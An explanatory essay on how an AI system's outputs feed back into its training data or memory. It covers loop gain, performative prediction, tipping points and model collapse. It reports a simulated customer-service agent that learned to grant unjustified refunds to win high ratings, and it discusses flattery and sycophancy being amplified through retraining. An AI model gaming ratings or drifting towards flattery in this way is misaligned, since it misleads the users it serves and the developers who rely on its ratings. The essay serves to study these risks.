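# Feedback loops between an AI system's outputs and its future training data or memory

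## What does it mean for an AI system to learn from its own outputs?

An AI system learns from its own outputs when something it has produced comes back to it and changes what it produces next. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated customer-service agent that granted an unjustified refund and got a high rating. The agent stored the episode in its memory, consulted that memory in later conversations, and came to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings.

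This agent was in a feedback loop, a cycle in which a system's outputs affect the data, memories or feedback that shape its later outputs. Nobody had retrained or attacked it. Such loops matter because developers never get a system's behaviour exactly right. Once the behaviour has moved a little from where it began, the loop may shrink, preserve or enlarge the deviation. If the loop enlarges it, we would want to know whether the system's values could change faster than by steady accumulation, or even all at once.

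### Training and memory

An AI system can learn from its own outputs in two different ways. Training on them changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to text. Storing them in memory changes the text the model later reads, but not its weights.

Training happens in stages. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict a huge and general body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting model is fluent and broadly knowledgeable but not yet suited to any particular job. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it then learns to imitate a much smaller, chosen set of example responses. Neither stage requires model-written text, though developers may well include some.

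Reinforcement learning requires a model to learn from its own outputs. The model writes responses, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. Sometimes the score comes from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Often it comes from human preferences. In that case, people compare responses, developers train a separate "reward model" on the comparisons, and the reward model scores the responses. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places direct preference optimization (DPO) in a family of methods that learn directly from preference data, without a reward model. DPO takes pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely and the rejected one less likely. *Controllable AI* (2026) distinguishes reinforcement learning from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) because developers optimize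 the model over its own outputs. The feedback loop is therefore a normal part of the method, though its effects can be accidental.

Retrieved memory is simpler. Software around the model saves records of past work, searches them when a new task arrives, and pastes the relevant ones into the context window, the text the model processes when it answers. Deleting the records removes their effect, because the model itself has not changed.

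### The routes by which outputs return

An AI system learns from its own outputs most directly through training data. A model generates text for training, known as synthetic data, and the next model is trained on it. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 among the sources of that model's synthetic data. Each cycle of this loop runs from one model to its successor, which usually takes months. What carries over depends on how the developer trains. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested the two main arrangements in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. In restarted training, every cycle begins with a fresh copy of the original model, so only the data pass from one generation to the next. In continual training, every cycle trains the latest model further, so the weights carry over as well. OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra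 is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model, so the step from the GPT-5 models is closer to restarted training.

An AI system can also learn from scores given to its outputs, and this second route can be much faster. The company Cursor makes a coding assistant called Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company puts a version of the model in front of users, converts their reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, checks the result for regressions and releases it. The whole process takes about five hours, and users mostly react within an hour of a suggested edit. Each cycle starts from the weights produced by the last one, so the effects of earlier users' reactions carry over. Run continuously, the process could repeat more than 140 times a month.

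With stored memory, which carries over only text, a turn of the feedback loop can be even shorter because it lasts only as long as one task. The agent had a record of the refund as soon as the conversation ended, and could use it in the next similar conversation.

The last route runs through users and the public web, outside the developer's control. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) gives an example in which some people let a model tag their photographs before posting them, others write the tags by hand, and a developer later scrapes the tagged pictures to train the next tagging model. This route carries over published text, along with any habits and tastes people have picked up from the models they use. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24 percent of crawlable web pages held AI-generated or AI-edited text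 in August 2026, and that the share had been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. This figure counts pages before any filtering by developers, so it is not the share of AI text in a model's training data.

The time it takes for outputs published on the web to reach a new model varies. OpenAI crawled pages for GPT-6 Astra from about 2013 until May 2026 and put the model on the European market that September, so the gap between a page's publication and the model's release could be less than four months or could be years.

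A single product can use all the training routes at once. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, chats and coding sessions that users agreed to share, employees' use of internal versions, synthetic data from unreleased Anthropic models, and web pages crawled as late as July 2026, the month of release. Neither company gives proportions. The disclosures establish that outputs can return as training data, but not that any particular behaviour grows when they do.

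### Drift, feedback and loop gain

Drift is any change in a system's behaviour or values away from where it started, and it can happen without a feedback loop. If a developer's raters slightly favour flattering answers, a model may drift towards flattery even if none of its outputs are fed back into its training data or memory.

Feedback is positive when the returning output amplifies a deviation and negative when it counteracts it. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives an everyday example of each. In the positive example, a video site predicts that people will watch a certain video and displays it prominently, which leads people to watch it and fulfils the prediction. In the negative example, a navigation service predicts that a road will be clear and sends drivers down it, which causes a traffic jam.

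How strong the feedback is matters as much as its direction. The loop gain, g, is the share of a deviation that one turn of the loop reproduces. Say a model scores 10 points higher on flattery than it did at the start. If the next model, trained on its outputs and under no other pressure, scores 8 points higher, then g is 0.8. Now add a constant push d that arrives every turn regardless of what the model does, such as the raters' mild taste for flattery. If x is the deviation, then

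x(next) = g·x + d.

Start with x = 0 and let d = 1. The table gives x after various numbers of turns.

| Turns | g = 0 (no feedback) | g = 0.8 | g = 1 | g = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 3.4 | 5 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 1 | 4.5 | 10 | 15.9 |
| 20 | 1 | 4.9 | 20 | 57.3 |
| 40 | 1 | 5.0 | 40 | 442.6 |

After n turns, x equals d·(1 + g + g² + … + gⁿ⁻¹), because each earlier push d has been multiplied by g once for every turn since. When g is between 0 and 1, old pushes fade and the sum approaches d/(1 − g), which is 5 here. When g is 1, x rises by d every turn. When g is 1.1, old pushes grow, and each step is 10 percent bigger than the one before. Hardt derives the same recursion for a predictor that a company keeps retraining on data the predictor has influenced. The constant term is the "stable signal", the part of the data that does not depend on the model, such as a video's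 actual quality. When the feedback coefficient is exactly 1, the recursion has no resting point.

In this model, drift grows at a constant rate only if each turn of the loop preserves all of the existing deviation and adds the same amount again. People naturally picture drift this way, but it is the borderline case. If each turn loses some of the existing deviation, drift slows and approaches a ceiling. If each turn amplifies it, drift accelerates. Continual training may stay near the borderline for a while, since the weights persist by default, but nothing in the model keeps it there.

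Positive feedback causes runaway, meaning change that grows with each turn until something stops it, only when the gain is above 1, although people often assume it always does. In the column for g = 0.8, positive feedback makes the drift five times what the push alone would have produced. At g = 0.99 the factor would be a hundred, which could be harmful, but the drift would still have a limit and would decay if the push were removed.

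Gain is also measured per turn, and the length of a turn varies widely between routes. Twenty turns at g = 1.1 would take about four days in a loop that closes every five hours, but nearly seven years if each turn took four months. A small excess over 1 in a fast loop may therefore be more urgent than a large one in a slow loop. A small excess is also harder to detect than the last row of the table suggests, because after five turns the three feedback columns show 3.4, 5 and 6.1, which a noisy measurement could easily confuse.

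The gain g depends on more than the route the outputs take. Taori and Hashimoto imagine a set of photographs of women who work in healthcare. The pictures don't show who is a doctor and who is a nurse, and 67 percent are labeled "nurse". A model that always picks the likelier label will label every new photograph "nurse". Adding as many of these as there were old photographs raises the share of nurses to 83 percent. A model that instead picks labels at random in the proportions it has seen keeps the share at 67 percent. The data and the route are the same in both cases, but measured from an even split, the first model doubles the surplus of nurses (a gain of 2) and the second preserves it (a gain of 1). The first model cannot keep doubling the surplus, because the share cannot pass 100 percent. Real gains vary in this way with the size of the deviation, so the constant g in the table is a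 simplification.

### Narrowing, strengthening and switching

People who worry about models trained on their own text may mean any of several things, and evidence for one is often presented as evidence for another.

A model loses variety when rare words, unusual phrasings and minority opinions disappear from its outputs. Severe cases are called model collapse. A model can lose variety without becoming biased in a new direction.

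A trait is a measurable tendency, such as sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) or a fondness for some word, and it can strengthen while the model's writing remains varied. In some of the DPO runs by Roe and colleagues, the model's outputs at first became more varied as the trait grew, so a measure of model collapse would not have detected the trait's growth.

In a sudden switch, behaviour holds steady and then changes within a few turns, as the service agent's did about 60 rounds into the 100-round refund simulation. Safety declined gradually, however, when Shao and colleagues tracked models that trained for 200 steps on tasks of their own making. Runaway can also be gradual, as it is at g = 1.1, where there is never a jump. A sudden switch does not prove that a deviation had been compounding for a long time, since a single well-rated refund may be enough to cause one.

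### Why values are hard to measure

It is easy to count how often a model uses a word, but someone has to think of counting it. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). A safety researcher had encountered the word a few times and asked colleagues to include it in a wider check of verbal tics. Reinforcement learning makes this a general problem. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) shows that it can strengthen traits the reward does not target. Developers have no particular reason to watch for changes in those traits.

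A single answer can't show a system's values, which here means what it favours across many situations, including ones where its aims conflict and ones no tester has thought of. For example, a model may decline to insult someone because its training gave weight to people's feelings or because it learned to avoid a list of words, and the wording of the refusal can be the same in both cases.

Most experiments therefore measure traits as stand-ins. Roe and colleagues asked a model 12 questions for each trait and had another model, GPT-4o-mini, score the answers from 1 to 100. To avoid mistaking scoring noise for amplification, they counted a trait as amplified only if its score at the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points higher than that of the first model given the trait. They concede that the exercise is subjective and that 12 questions cannot capture everything a trait might involve.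 If the score for misanthropy rises, the model is giving more misanthropic answers to those questions, but the score does not measure whether it would also treat people worse when doing real work.

A capped scale can also make an amplifying loop look stable. A trait that already scores 95 out of 100 can rise only 5 more points, even if the loop's gain is well above 1.

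## When does a feedback loop settle, and when does it run away?

In a feedback loop, the data respond to the model, and the next model responds to the data. The loop gain is the product of these two responses, so a loop can settle because either one is weak. Performative prediction, the study of models whose deployment changes their own later training data, formalizes this. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a bank that expects a loan applicant to default, charges a high interest rate to cover the risk, and thereby makes default more likely.

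### The condition for settling

Perdomo and colleagues write θ for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Ordinary learning theory assumes one fixed distribution of data. They replace it with a distribution map, D(θ), which assigns to every model the distribution of data that will appear once people use that model. Retraining then means collecting data under the current model and fitting the next model to them:

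θ(next) = the θ′ with the lowest average loss ℓ(z; θ′) over data z from D(θ).

The loss ℓ(z; θ′) measures how badly model θ′ fits a data point z. Perdomo and colleagues call this retraining procedure repeated risk minimization, where "risk" means the average loss. A model is performatively stable if it is already the best fit to the data that its own use produces, so retraining gives back the same model.

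In a simplified version of one of their examples, a coin lands heads with probability ½ + μ + εθ when the published forecast is ½ + θ. Here μ is the coin's own bias and ε is the influence of the forecast. Retraining sets the next forecast to the observed frequency, which gives θ(next) = μ + εθ. This is the drift recursion x(next) = g·x + d again, with ε as the gain and μ as the constant push. If μ is 0.1 and ε is 0.3, θ approaches μ/(1 − ε), or about 0.143, and the forecast settles at about a 64 percent chance of heads.

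A stable forecast does not always have the lowest error. If the forecast were 75 percent, heads would come up only 67.5 percent of the time, but the average squared error would be lower than at the stable forecast, because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, distinguish this "steering" of outcomes from learning. Repeated risk minimization does not optimize for steering, because each round treats the data as fixed.

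For models in general, the theorem uses three bounds. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data distribution moves when the parameters move by one unit, measured by the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into another. The smoothness β limits how much the slope of the loss changes when a data point moves by one unit. The curvature γ is a minimum for how sharply the loss bends upward around its lowest point. The larger γ is, the less that lowest point can shift when the slope changes by a given amount.

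Two models that differ by one unit therefore produce data that differ by at most ε. That changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ, which moves the minimum by at most εβ/γ. So one round of retraining multiplies the gap between any two models by at most εβ/γ, and if

ε < γ/β

the gap shrinks every round. Retraining then converges to a single stable model from any starting point.

Perdomo and colleagues also prove that retraining can fail to converge when ε reaches γ/β, though it may still converge because εβ/γ is only an upper bound on the size of the gain. In their simulation of credit scoring, applicants adjusted three of ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, to look more creditworthy. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly, but failed to settle when they responded strongly. In a version with two features, retraining oscillated when it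 failed to settle. A loop that oscillates like this has a negative gain, so each round reverses the sign of the deviation, and the swings widen if the gain is below −1.

The theorem gives little assurance that retraining a language model will settle, because it requires the loss to bend upward in every direction, and large neural networks have many directions in which the loss is nearly flat. Perdomo and colleagues show that if γ is zero, retraining can fail to settle no matter how weakly the model influences the data. A trait that the loss barely measures plausibly lies in one of these flat directions, where a small change in the data could shift it a lot.

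The theorem also assumes that a small change in the model produces only a small change in the data. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call such restrictions "patently false in practice". For example, if a doctor treats every patient above a certain predicted risk, a tiny rise past that threshold triggers treatment, which changes the outcome. Perdomo and colleagues give a minimal example in which the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least ½, and 1 whenever it is lower. Retraining then makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

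No single forecast is stable in that example. Farina and Perdomo prove that, however strongly models influence the data, there is always a random mixture of models that is stable in a weaker sense, meaning that no single model would have fitted the mixture's data better on average. In the example, a developer could issue a forecast of ½ half the time and one just below ½ the other half. Outcomes would then split evenly, and no fixed forecast would be more than slightly better than ½. But the number of deployments their method needs grows with the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for a language model with billions of them. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that a single stable model may not exist when influence is strong. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that finding one becomes intractable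 in the worst case almost exactly at the threshold, unless there is an efficient way to find equilibria in games, which few expect.

### How a weak signal can outlast a strong echo

Hardt asks what happens when the model's influence is large. Let f(x) be a platform's prediction of how long people will watch video x. Once the platform acts on f, the average watch time is

αf*(x) + βf(x),

where f* is the stable signal (the video's quality), α is the strength of that signal and β is the strength of the model's own influence. This β has nothing to do with the smoothness in Perdomo's theorem. To choose its next prediction, a, the platform minimizes the squared error plus a penalty on large predictions, (a − y)² + δa², where y is the watch time. On average, the slope of this expression is zero when a equals the average watch time divided by 1 + δ. So

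f(next) = (αf* + βf)/(1 + δ).

Setting f(next) equal to f gives the resting point, αf*/(1 + δ − β). Subtracting the resting point from both sides shows that each turn multiplies the distance to it by the loop gain, β/(1 + δ).

Suppose watch time is 10 percent quality and 90 percent the platform's own ranking, with no penalty. The gain is 0.9 and the resting point is exactly f*, so the predictions end up measuring quality. Each turn removes a tenth of any initial error, so the error halves about every seven turns. Quality determines the resting point, even though it has one-ninth the weight of the ranking, because it is added again every turn while the effect of the initial ranking fades.

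If β rises to 1.5, the gain is above 1 and the predictions run away. A penalty of δ = 3 brings the gain down to 0.375, and the predictions settle at 0.04 times f*. They are far too small, but they keep the right proportions to one another and so rank the videos correctly. Hardt's claim is about these proportions, which give the direction of the prediction vector.

Normalization achieves the same result without a penalty. After each round, the platform rescales its predictions to a fixed overall size before using them. This prevents the model's own contribution from growing until the signal is negligible beside it. If φ is the angle between the predictions and the stable signal, each round multiplies tan(φ/2) by at most β/(α + β). With α = 0.1 and β = 1.5, this factor is 0.94, so the error halves in about 11 rounds. Hardt proves that normalization works for positive feedback of any strength,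 unless the predictions start exactly opposite to the signal.

The proof assumes that the loop amplifies everything equally. Hardt's second theorem allows unequal amplification, provided that no direction at right angles to the signal grows by a factor of more than α + β, where β is now the feedback along the signal. Suppose a loop multiplies helpfulness, the signal, by 1.0 each turn and flattery by 1.3, with α = 0.1. Because 1.3 exceeds 1.1, any trace of flattery grows relative to helpfulness. Rescaling prevents unlimited growth, but the model settles about 71 degrees away from the signal, so what it has learned is mostly flattery.

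### What is the stable signal for a model's values?

The stable signal is easy to identify for watch time, but every candidate for values has a weakness. Automatic checks do not depend on the model, but they measure competence rather than values. Text that people wrote before chatbots existed cannot have been influenced by them, but it contains few examples of how an AI agent should behave when a customer asks for an undeserved refund, for instance. A written statement of principles stays the same from one cycle to the next, but if a model grades the answers against it, the interpretation can drift as the model changes, and the grades then belong partly to β. Human raters come closest to a stable signal, as long as using the models does not change their taste.

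A stable signal can still be bad. The raters' mild preference for flattery does not depend on the model, so in Hardt's equations it is part of f*, and retraining will recover it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, where nothing people hear challenges what they believe. Developers who see a loop settle can tell that the model matches its data, but not whether either is right.

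Some questions may have no stable signal at all. If no independent data bear on how a model should treat copies of itself, α is zero for that value and the factor β/(α + β) is 1. Nothing then pulls the value back, so it stays wherever chance or an earlier stage of training left it. For ordinary text, the comparable quantity is the amount of fresh human writing that enters each cycle, which affects variety as well as values.

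The result still gives some grounds for optimism. If values are mainly priorities, such as honesty before politeness, then recovering their relative strengths is most of what a developer wants. The lost information about their overall strength matters less, though a model that has the right priorities at 4 percent of their proper strength might stop following them under slight pressure.

Hardt's penalty pulls predictions towards zero. In reinforcement learning, developers commonly penalize a model for moving away from a reference model, and whether this stabilizes the loop also depends on which reference they choose. Suppose a deviation has a gain of 1.5 and the penalty is δ = 3. If the reference is the original model, the gain falls to 1.5/(1 + 3), or 0.375, and the deviation shrinks. If the reference is the latest version, the gain falls only to (1.5 + 3)/(1 + 3), or 1.125, so the deviation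 still grows, but more slowly.

### Several models, and learning too fast

Models also learn from one another's outputs, especially through the web. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) extends the theory to this case with a matrix whose entries bound how far each model moves after retraining when another model moves by one unit. The matrix's spectral radius is the factor by which the whole network multiplies a deviation in each round of retraining, in the long run. If it is below 1, retraining settles.

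Suppose model A moves by 2 units for each unit of change in B, while B moves by 0.4 for each unit of change in A, and neither affects itself. A deviation in A returns two turns later at 0.8 of its original size, so it fades. If B moved by 0.6 instead, the deviation would return at 1.2 times its original size and grow. Neither developer would find this loop by checking whether its own model's outputs went straight back into its training data. Above the threshold, Mahrous and Di Pietro construct networks in which no learner with only local information can avoid steadily accumulating losses. These are worst cases, and other networks above the threshold may still settle.

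Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, found a different kind of failure. In their model, several agents forecast the same outcome, as hedge funds forecast a price, and each forecast pushes the outcome in the opposite direction. The agents adjust their forecasts step by step, and the learning rate sets how large the steps are. The forecasts converge if the steps are small enough, but for any fixed learning rate, they become chaotic once the agents' total influence is high enough. They then never settle or repeat, and forecasts that start almost identical can end up far apart. A single agent with enough influence can cause this chaos alone.

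In the paper's simulation, the forecast should settle at 0.7. The update rule implies a gain of 1 − 4.2η(1 + L) near that point, where η is the learning rate. The paper reports chaos at L = 14 and η = 0.05, where the gain is −2.15 and each correction overshoots by more than twice the original error. Halving the learning rate changes the gain to −0.58, so small errors fade. Doubling 1 + L as well, for example by adding agents, returns the gain to −2.15.

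Chaos of this kind can make behaviour change sharply from one turn to the next, but it is not runaway, because the forecasts stay between 0 and 1 and show no overall trend. It also depends on feedback that opposes the deviation, so it is a poor model of flattery that leads to more flattery. It is a better model of developers who overcorrect. If a team responded to each measured excess of flattery with a correction more than twice the size needed, its model would swing back and forth by increasing amounts.

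### Why runaway is not yet a jump

When the gain is constant and above 1, the deviation x grows exponentially. On a chart this growth can look sudden, because the deviation stays too small to notice for a long time and then fills the page, but the gain is the same throughout. After any given number of turns, x is proportional to the push d, so a 1 percent stronger push produces a 1 percent larger deviation.

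An abrupt transition is a jump from one stable pattern to another after a small further change in conditions. A loop with constant gain cannot produce one, since x = g·x + d has only one solution (or none, when g is 1) and there is no second pattern to jump to. The gain has to vary with the deviation. A simple map with this property is

x(next) = d + 2x²/(1 + x²).

Here x is the strength of flattery, d is the steady push from raters, and the last term is what the loop returns. When flattery is faint, hardly anyone rewards it, and at x = 0.1 the loop returns only 0.02. At x = 1 it returns 1, and it can never return more than 2. The local gain, the factor by which one turn multiplies a small extra deviation, is 4x/(1 + x²)². It rises from 0 to a peak of 1.30 near x = 0.58 and then falls again. The numbers are made up for illustration, but the shape is plausible wherever a behaviour has to pass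 some threshold before it is rewarded, which may be true of people's willingness to rely on an AI system.

*Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems* (Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues, 2001) applies the same equation, in continuous time, to shallow lakes. Here x is the load of nutrients that clouds the water, d is the nutrient inflow from farms and towns, and the curved term is their recycling within the lake.

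For most small values of d, the map has two stable fixed points with an unstable one between them. The loop settles at the lower stable point if it starts below the unstable one, and at the higher stable point if it starts above it.

| Push d | Low state | Unstable point | High state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.67 | 1.32 |
| 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 1.46 |
| 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 1.53 |
| 0.14 | none | none | 1.55 |

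As d rises, the low state and the unstable point approach each other. They meet at d ≈ 0.135 and vanish, leaving only the high state. So raising d from 0.13 to 0.14 moves the loop's resting point from 0.23 to 1.55. If the gain had stayed at its local value of 0.84, the same change would have moved the resting point by about 0.06.

An S-shaped response alone does not produce a jump. According to Scheffer and colleagues, the returning term's maximum slope must also exceed the decay rate, which in the map means that the local gain must exceed 1 somewhere. With 1.5 in place of 2, the curve has the same shape, but its gain peaks at 0.97 and the loop responds smoothly to any change in d. In another case, from Hardt, users' responses follow an S-curve in the model's score and the developer trains with the standard loss for yes-or-no outcomes. The score still follows the simple linear recursion,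 which has one resting point and no jump when feedback is below 1.

### The long quiet before the leap

A jump between resting points can be slow, for example when the map starts at x = 0.23, a resting point for d = 0.13, and d rises to 0.14.

| Turn | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x at d = 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
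| x at d = 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 1.13 | 1.52 |

In the first 20 turns x rises by only 0.13, but between turns 30 and 40 it rises by 0.93. The low state no longer exists, but near its old position the loop still returns almost exactly the value it receives, so x moves through that region slowly.

The early turns are slow and also misleading, because the steps shrink as they would if the loop were approaching a ceiling. The first step is 0.010, the second 0.009 and the tenth 0.005. At turn 11, x passes 0.30 and begins to accelerate, whereas an analyst who assumed a constant gain from the first two steps would have predicted that it would level off at about 0.30.

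The length of the quiet period depends on how far the push exceeds the threshold. At d = 0.15, the leap takes about half as long to come. Thirty turns of the loop take about six days at five hours each, but ten years at four months each, and by then a developer would probably have changed many other things.

### Why reversing the cause may not reverse the effect

Once the loop is in the high state, lowering d back to 0.13 only reduces x from 1.55 to 1.53. At d = 0.05, x is still 1.32. With the push removed (d = 0), x settles at 1, where the slightest downward disturbance would send it to 0. Only a negative d, which means pushing actively against flattery, is sure to end the high state. This is hysteresis, in which a system does not jump back when the change that caused the jump is undone. Scheffer and colleagues describe it in lakes, where cloudy water clears only after nutrients fall far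 below the level at which it turned cloudy.

A lake can also be restored by changing its state directly instead of its conditions. Scheffer and colleagues report that a drastic temporary reduction in fish, which stir up sediment and eat the small animals that graze on algae, can permanently return a lake to its clear state if nutrient levels are not too high. A developer can do something similar by restoring an earlier version of the model, which puts x back at 0.23. The restored model stays there if d has meanwhile returned to 0.13, but repeats the same 40 turns if d is still 0.14.

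### Jumps by accident

A loop can also jump while its low state still exists. At d = 0.13, the unstable point is at 0.36. If a single event, such as a batch of unusually flattering examples, raises x from 0.23 to 0.35, x falls back. If the event raises x to 0.40 instead, x keeps climbing and reaches 1.47 twenty turns later, even though the event is over and d never changed.

The size of the push needed to tip the system out of its low state depends on conditions that an observer may not be watching. As d rises from 0.10 to 0.13, the gap between the low state and the unstable point shrinks from 0.36 to 0.13. The resting level rises by only about 0.1, but a push little more than a third as large is now enough. Scheffer and Carpenter (2003), in *Catastrophic regime shifts in ecosystems*, describe how this happened to Caribbean coral reefs. Nutrients from the land encouraged algae, and fishing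 removed the fish that ate them, but the reefs looked much the same because sea urchins took over the grazing. Then a disease killed the urchins, and algae quickly overgrew the coral. None of the specialists who had studied the reefs for decades foresaw this. Scheffer and Carpenter warn that people too readily blame the visible event and neglect the slow change that made the system vulnerable. Investigators who traced an AI system's changed behaviour to one bad batch of data could make the same mistake.

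*Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) adds a case from climate science in which a system runs away without losing its resting point or being pushed by an accident. If conditions change steadily, the system trails behind its moving resting point, and the lag grows with the speed of the change. When the lag exceeds the distance to the edge of the safe region, the system escapes, even though a slower change to the same final conditions would have done no harm. Raising d in the map cannot cause this, because x then trails below the low state, on the side away from the unstable point. This kind of escape could happen to a model whose users or tasks changed faster than retraining could follow.

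A sudden change in a record of behaviour does not by itself prove that a loop has two stable states. Scheffer and Carpenter list other explanations, including an equally sudden change in outside conditions, which for an AI system might be a new reward model or a different set of users. They regard experiments as essential for a good diagnosis, and these are easier for AI developers than for ecologists, who can rarely duplicate a lake. A developer can run the same loop, under the same conditions, on copies of the model from before and after the change. If only one stable state exists, the two copies will converge. The test has to run long enough, though, because at d = 0.14 the copies would still look like separate stable states after 20 turns.

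## Why do models lose variety when trained on their own text?

A model trained on an earlier model's text learns from a finite sample, and every sample leaves something out. Over many generations, these omissions can add up to model collapse, a severe loss of variety or quality. If a developer could instead train each new model on a perfect record of the last one's behaviour, a loop with a gain of exactly 1 and no outside push should leave the model unchanged.

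### How rare cases disappear

Suppose a model uses a certain phrase in one response out of 1,000, and its developer samples 1,000 responses to train the next model. The chance that none of them contains the phrase is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. If none does, and the next model reproduces the frequencies in its training data, that model will never use the phrase. The sample could instead contain the phrase two or three times, which would make it more common in the next model. But later samples can reverse that gain, and once the phrase's frequency reaches zero, sampling can't bring it back.

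A real language model gives some probability even to phrases that are absent from its training data, which slows the loss of variety. Other errors speed it up. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) lists two that accumulate over generations alongside sampling error: limits on what a model of a given design can represent, and imperfections in the training procedure. The settings developers use to generate text can also keep some rare cases out of the training data. A low "temperature" makes likely words even likelier, and "top-p" sampling discards the least likely words.

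### Narrowing without a direction

A Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, loses variance on average when it is repeatedly refitted to its own samples. In each generation, we draw n = 100 samples from the current curve and fit a new one by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the samples most probable. The new variance is on average (n − 1)/n, or 99 percent, of the previous one, because samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the mean of the curve they came from. After 100 generations, the average variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, of the original.

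Most runs fall below this average because a few high ones pull it up. The median run keeps only about 13 percent. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 when calculating the variance corrects the bias and keeps the average at 100 percent, but the median still falls to about 36 percent. This happens because the errors multiply, so a 10 percent loss followed by a 10 percent gain leaves 99 percent.

Meanwhile, the centre of the curve moves in each generation by about a tenth of the current standard deviation, to the left or right with equal probability. The steps shrink along with the variance, so the centre eventually settles, at a root-mean-square distance of roughly one original standard deviation from where it began. The result is a very narrow curve whose position is determined by chance.

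Random sampling can also cause a trait to spread to every output or disappear. Suppose 5 percent of a model's outputs express the trait, the developer samples 100 outputs, and the next model expresses it at exactly the rate found in the sample. The next rate might be 3 percent or 8 percent, but its expected value is the current rate. If this process repeats, the rate eventually reaches 0 or 100 percent and stays there. Since the average over many runs must remain 5 percent, the trait reaches 100 percent in 5 percent of runs and disappears in the rest.

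This kind of takeover happens by chance, although it looks like runaway feedback. Under unbiased resampling, a trait that has risen to 8 percent by luck is no more likely to rise again than to fall back. Its expected rate stays at 8 percent, a gain of exactly 1, so collapse is not in itself positive feedback on a value. Collapse can still make a model strange, because about ten of 200 independent traits that each start at 5 percent would eventually take over.

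The time this takes grows in proportion to the number of samples per generation. With 100 samples, the rate takes about 40 generations on average to reach 0% or 100%. With a million, it would take about 400,000. Chance alone is therefore a serious threat only to things that occur a handful of times in the training data.

Low-temperature sampling does have a direction, toward the more likely choice. Suppose the trait is a choice between two words, and the model picks the rarer one 5 percent of the time. A temperature of 0.9 multiplies the logarithm of the odds by 1/0.9, or 1.11. If the developer uses this setting every generation, the rate falls to 3.7 percent after one generation and to about 0.02 percent after ten. Each generation moves the rate further from an even split, so this loop has a gain above 1, like the photograph tagger that always chose the likelier label. The loop cannot turn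 a rare trait into a dominant one, because it only reinforces what is already common.

### Should developers keep the old data?

*The Curse of Recursion* (Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) described collapse, and Alemohammad and colleagues described a similar decline in image generators and named it Model Autophagy Disorder. *SIGMA* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes this early work as showing that repeated self-training wears away the rare parts of the distribution first and can end in generic or degenerate text. Results were worst when each generation learned only from the previous generation's output.

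Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) objected that developers need not throw the old data away. The difference this makes is easy to calculate for a model that estimates a single number, such as an average, from batches of equal size. Under replacement, every new batch adds an independent error as large as the first, so after t generations the expected squared error is t times what it was at the start. Under accumulation, the newest batch is only 1/t of the pool. Its error moves the estimate by 1/t as much and adds 1/t² to the squared error. The total is

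1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²,

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 100 generations, replacement has multiplied the squared error by 100 and accumulation by 1.63.

Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) report in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* that later theoretical work extends the π²/6 bound well beyond this simple case. They also consider pure replacement unrealistic. Early documents on the Llama, GPT and Phi models show that developers reused old datasets and added newly collected web text, although they have disclosed much less since 2023. Because computing power is limited, Vu and colleagues think the most realistic assumption is that developers train on a sample of the accumulated pool.

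Keeping old data averages out random errors, but not consistent ones. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) cites Barzilai and Shamir (2025) for the point that accumulating data avoids collapse only under certain regularity conditions, and adds the example of variable screening. Analysts with thousands of candidate variables often first discard those that seem unrelated to the outcome. If the pooled labels, many of them written by models, rank the variables wrongly, a bigger pool only makes the wrong ranking more precise. Later models can't use a relevant variable that the analyst has discarded.

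### How much fresh text is enough?

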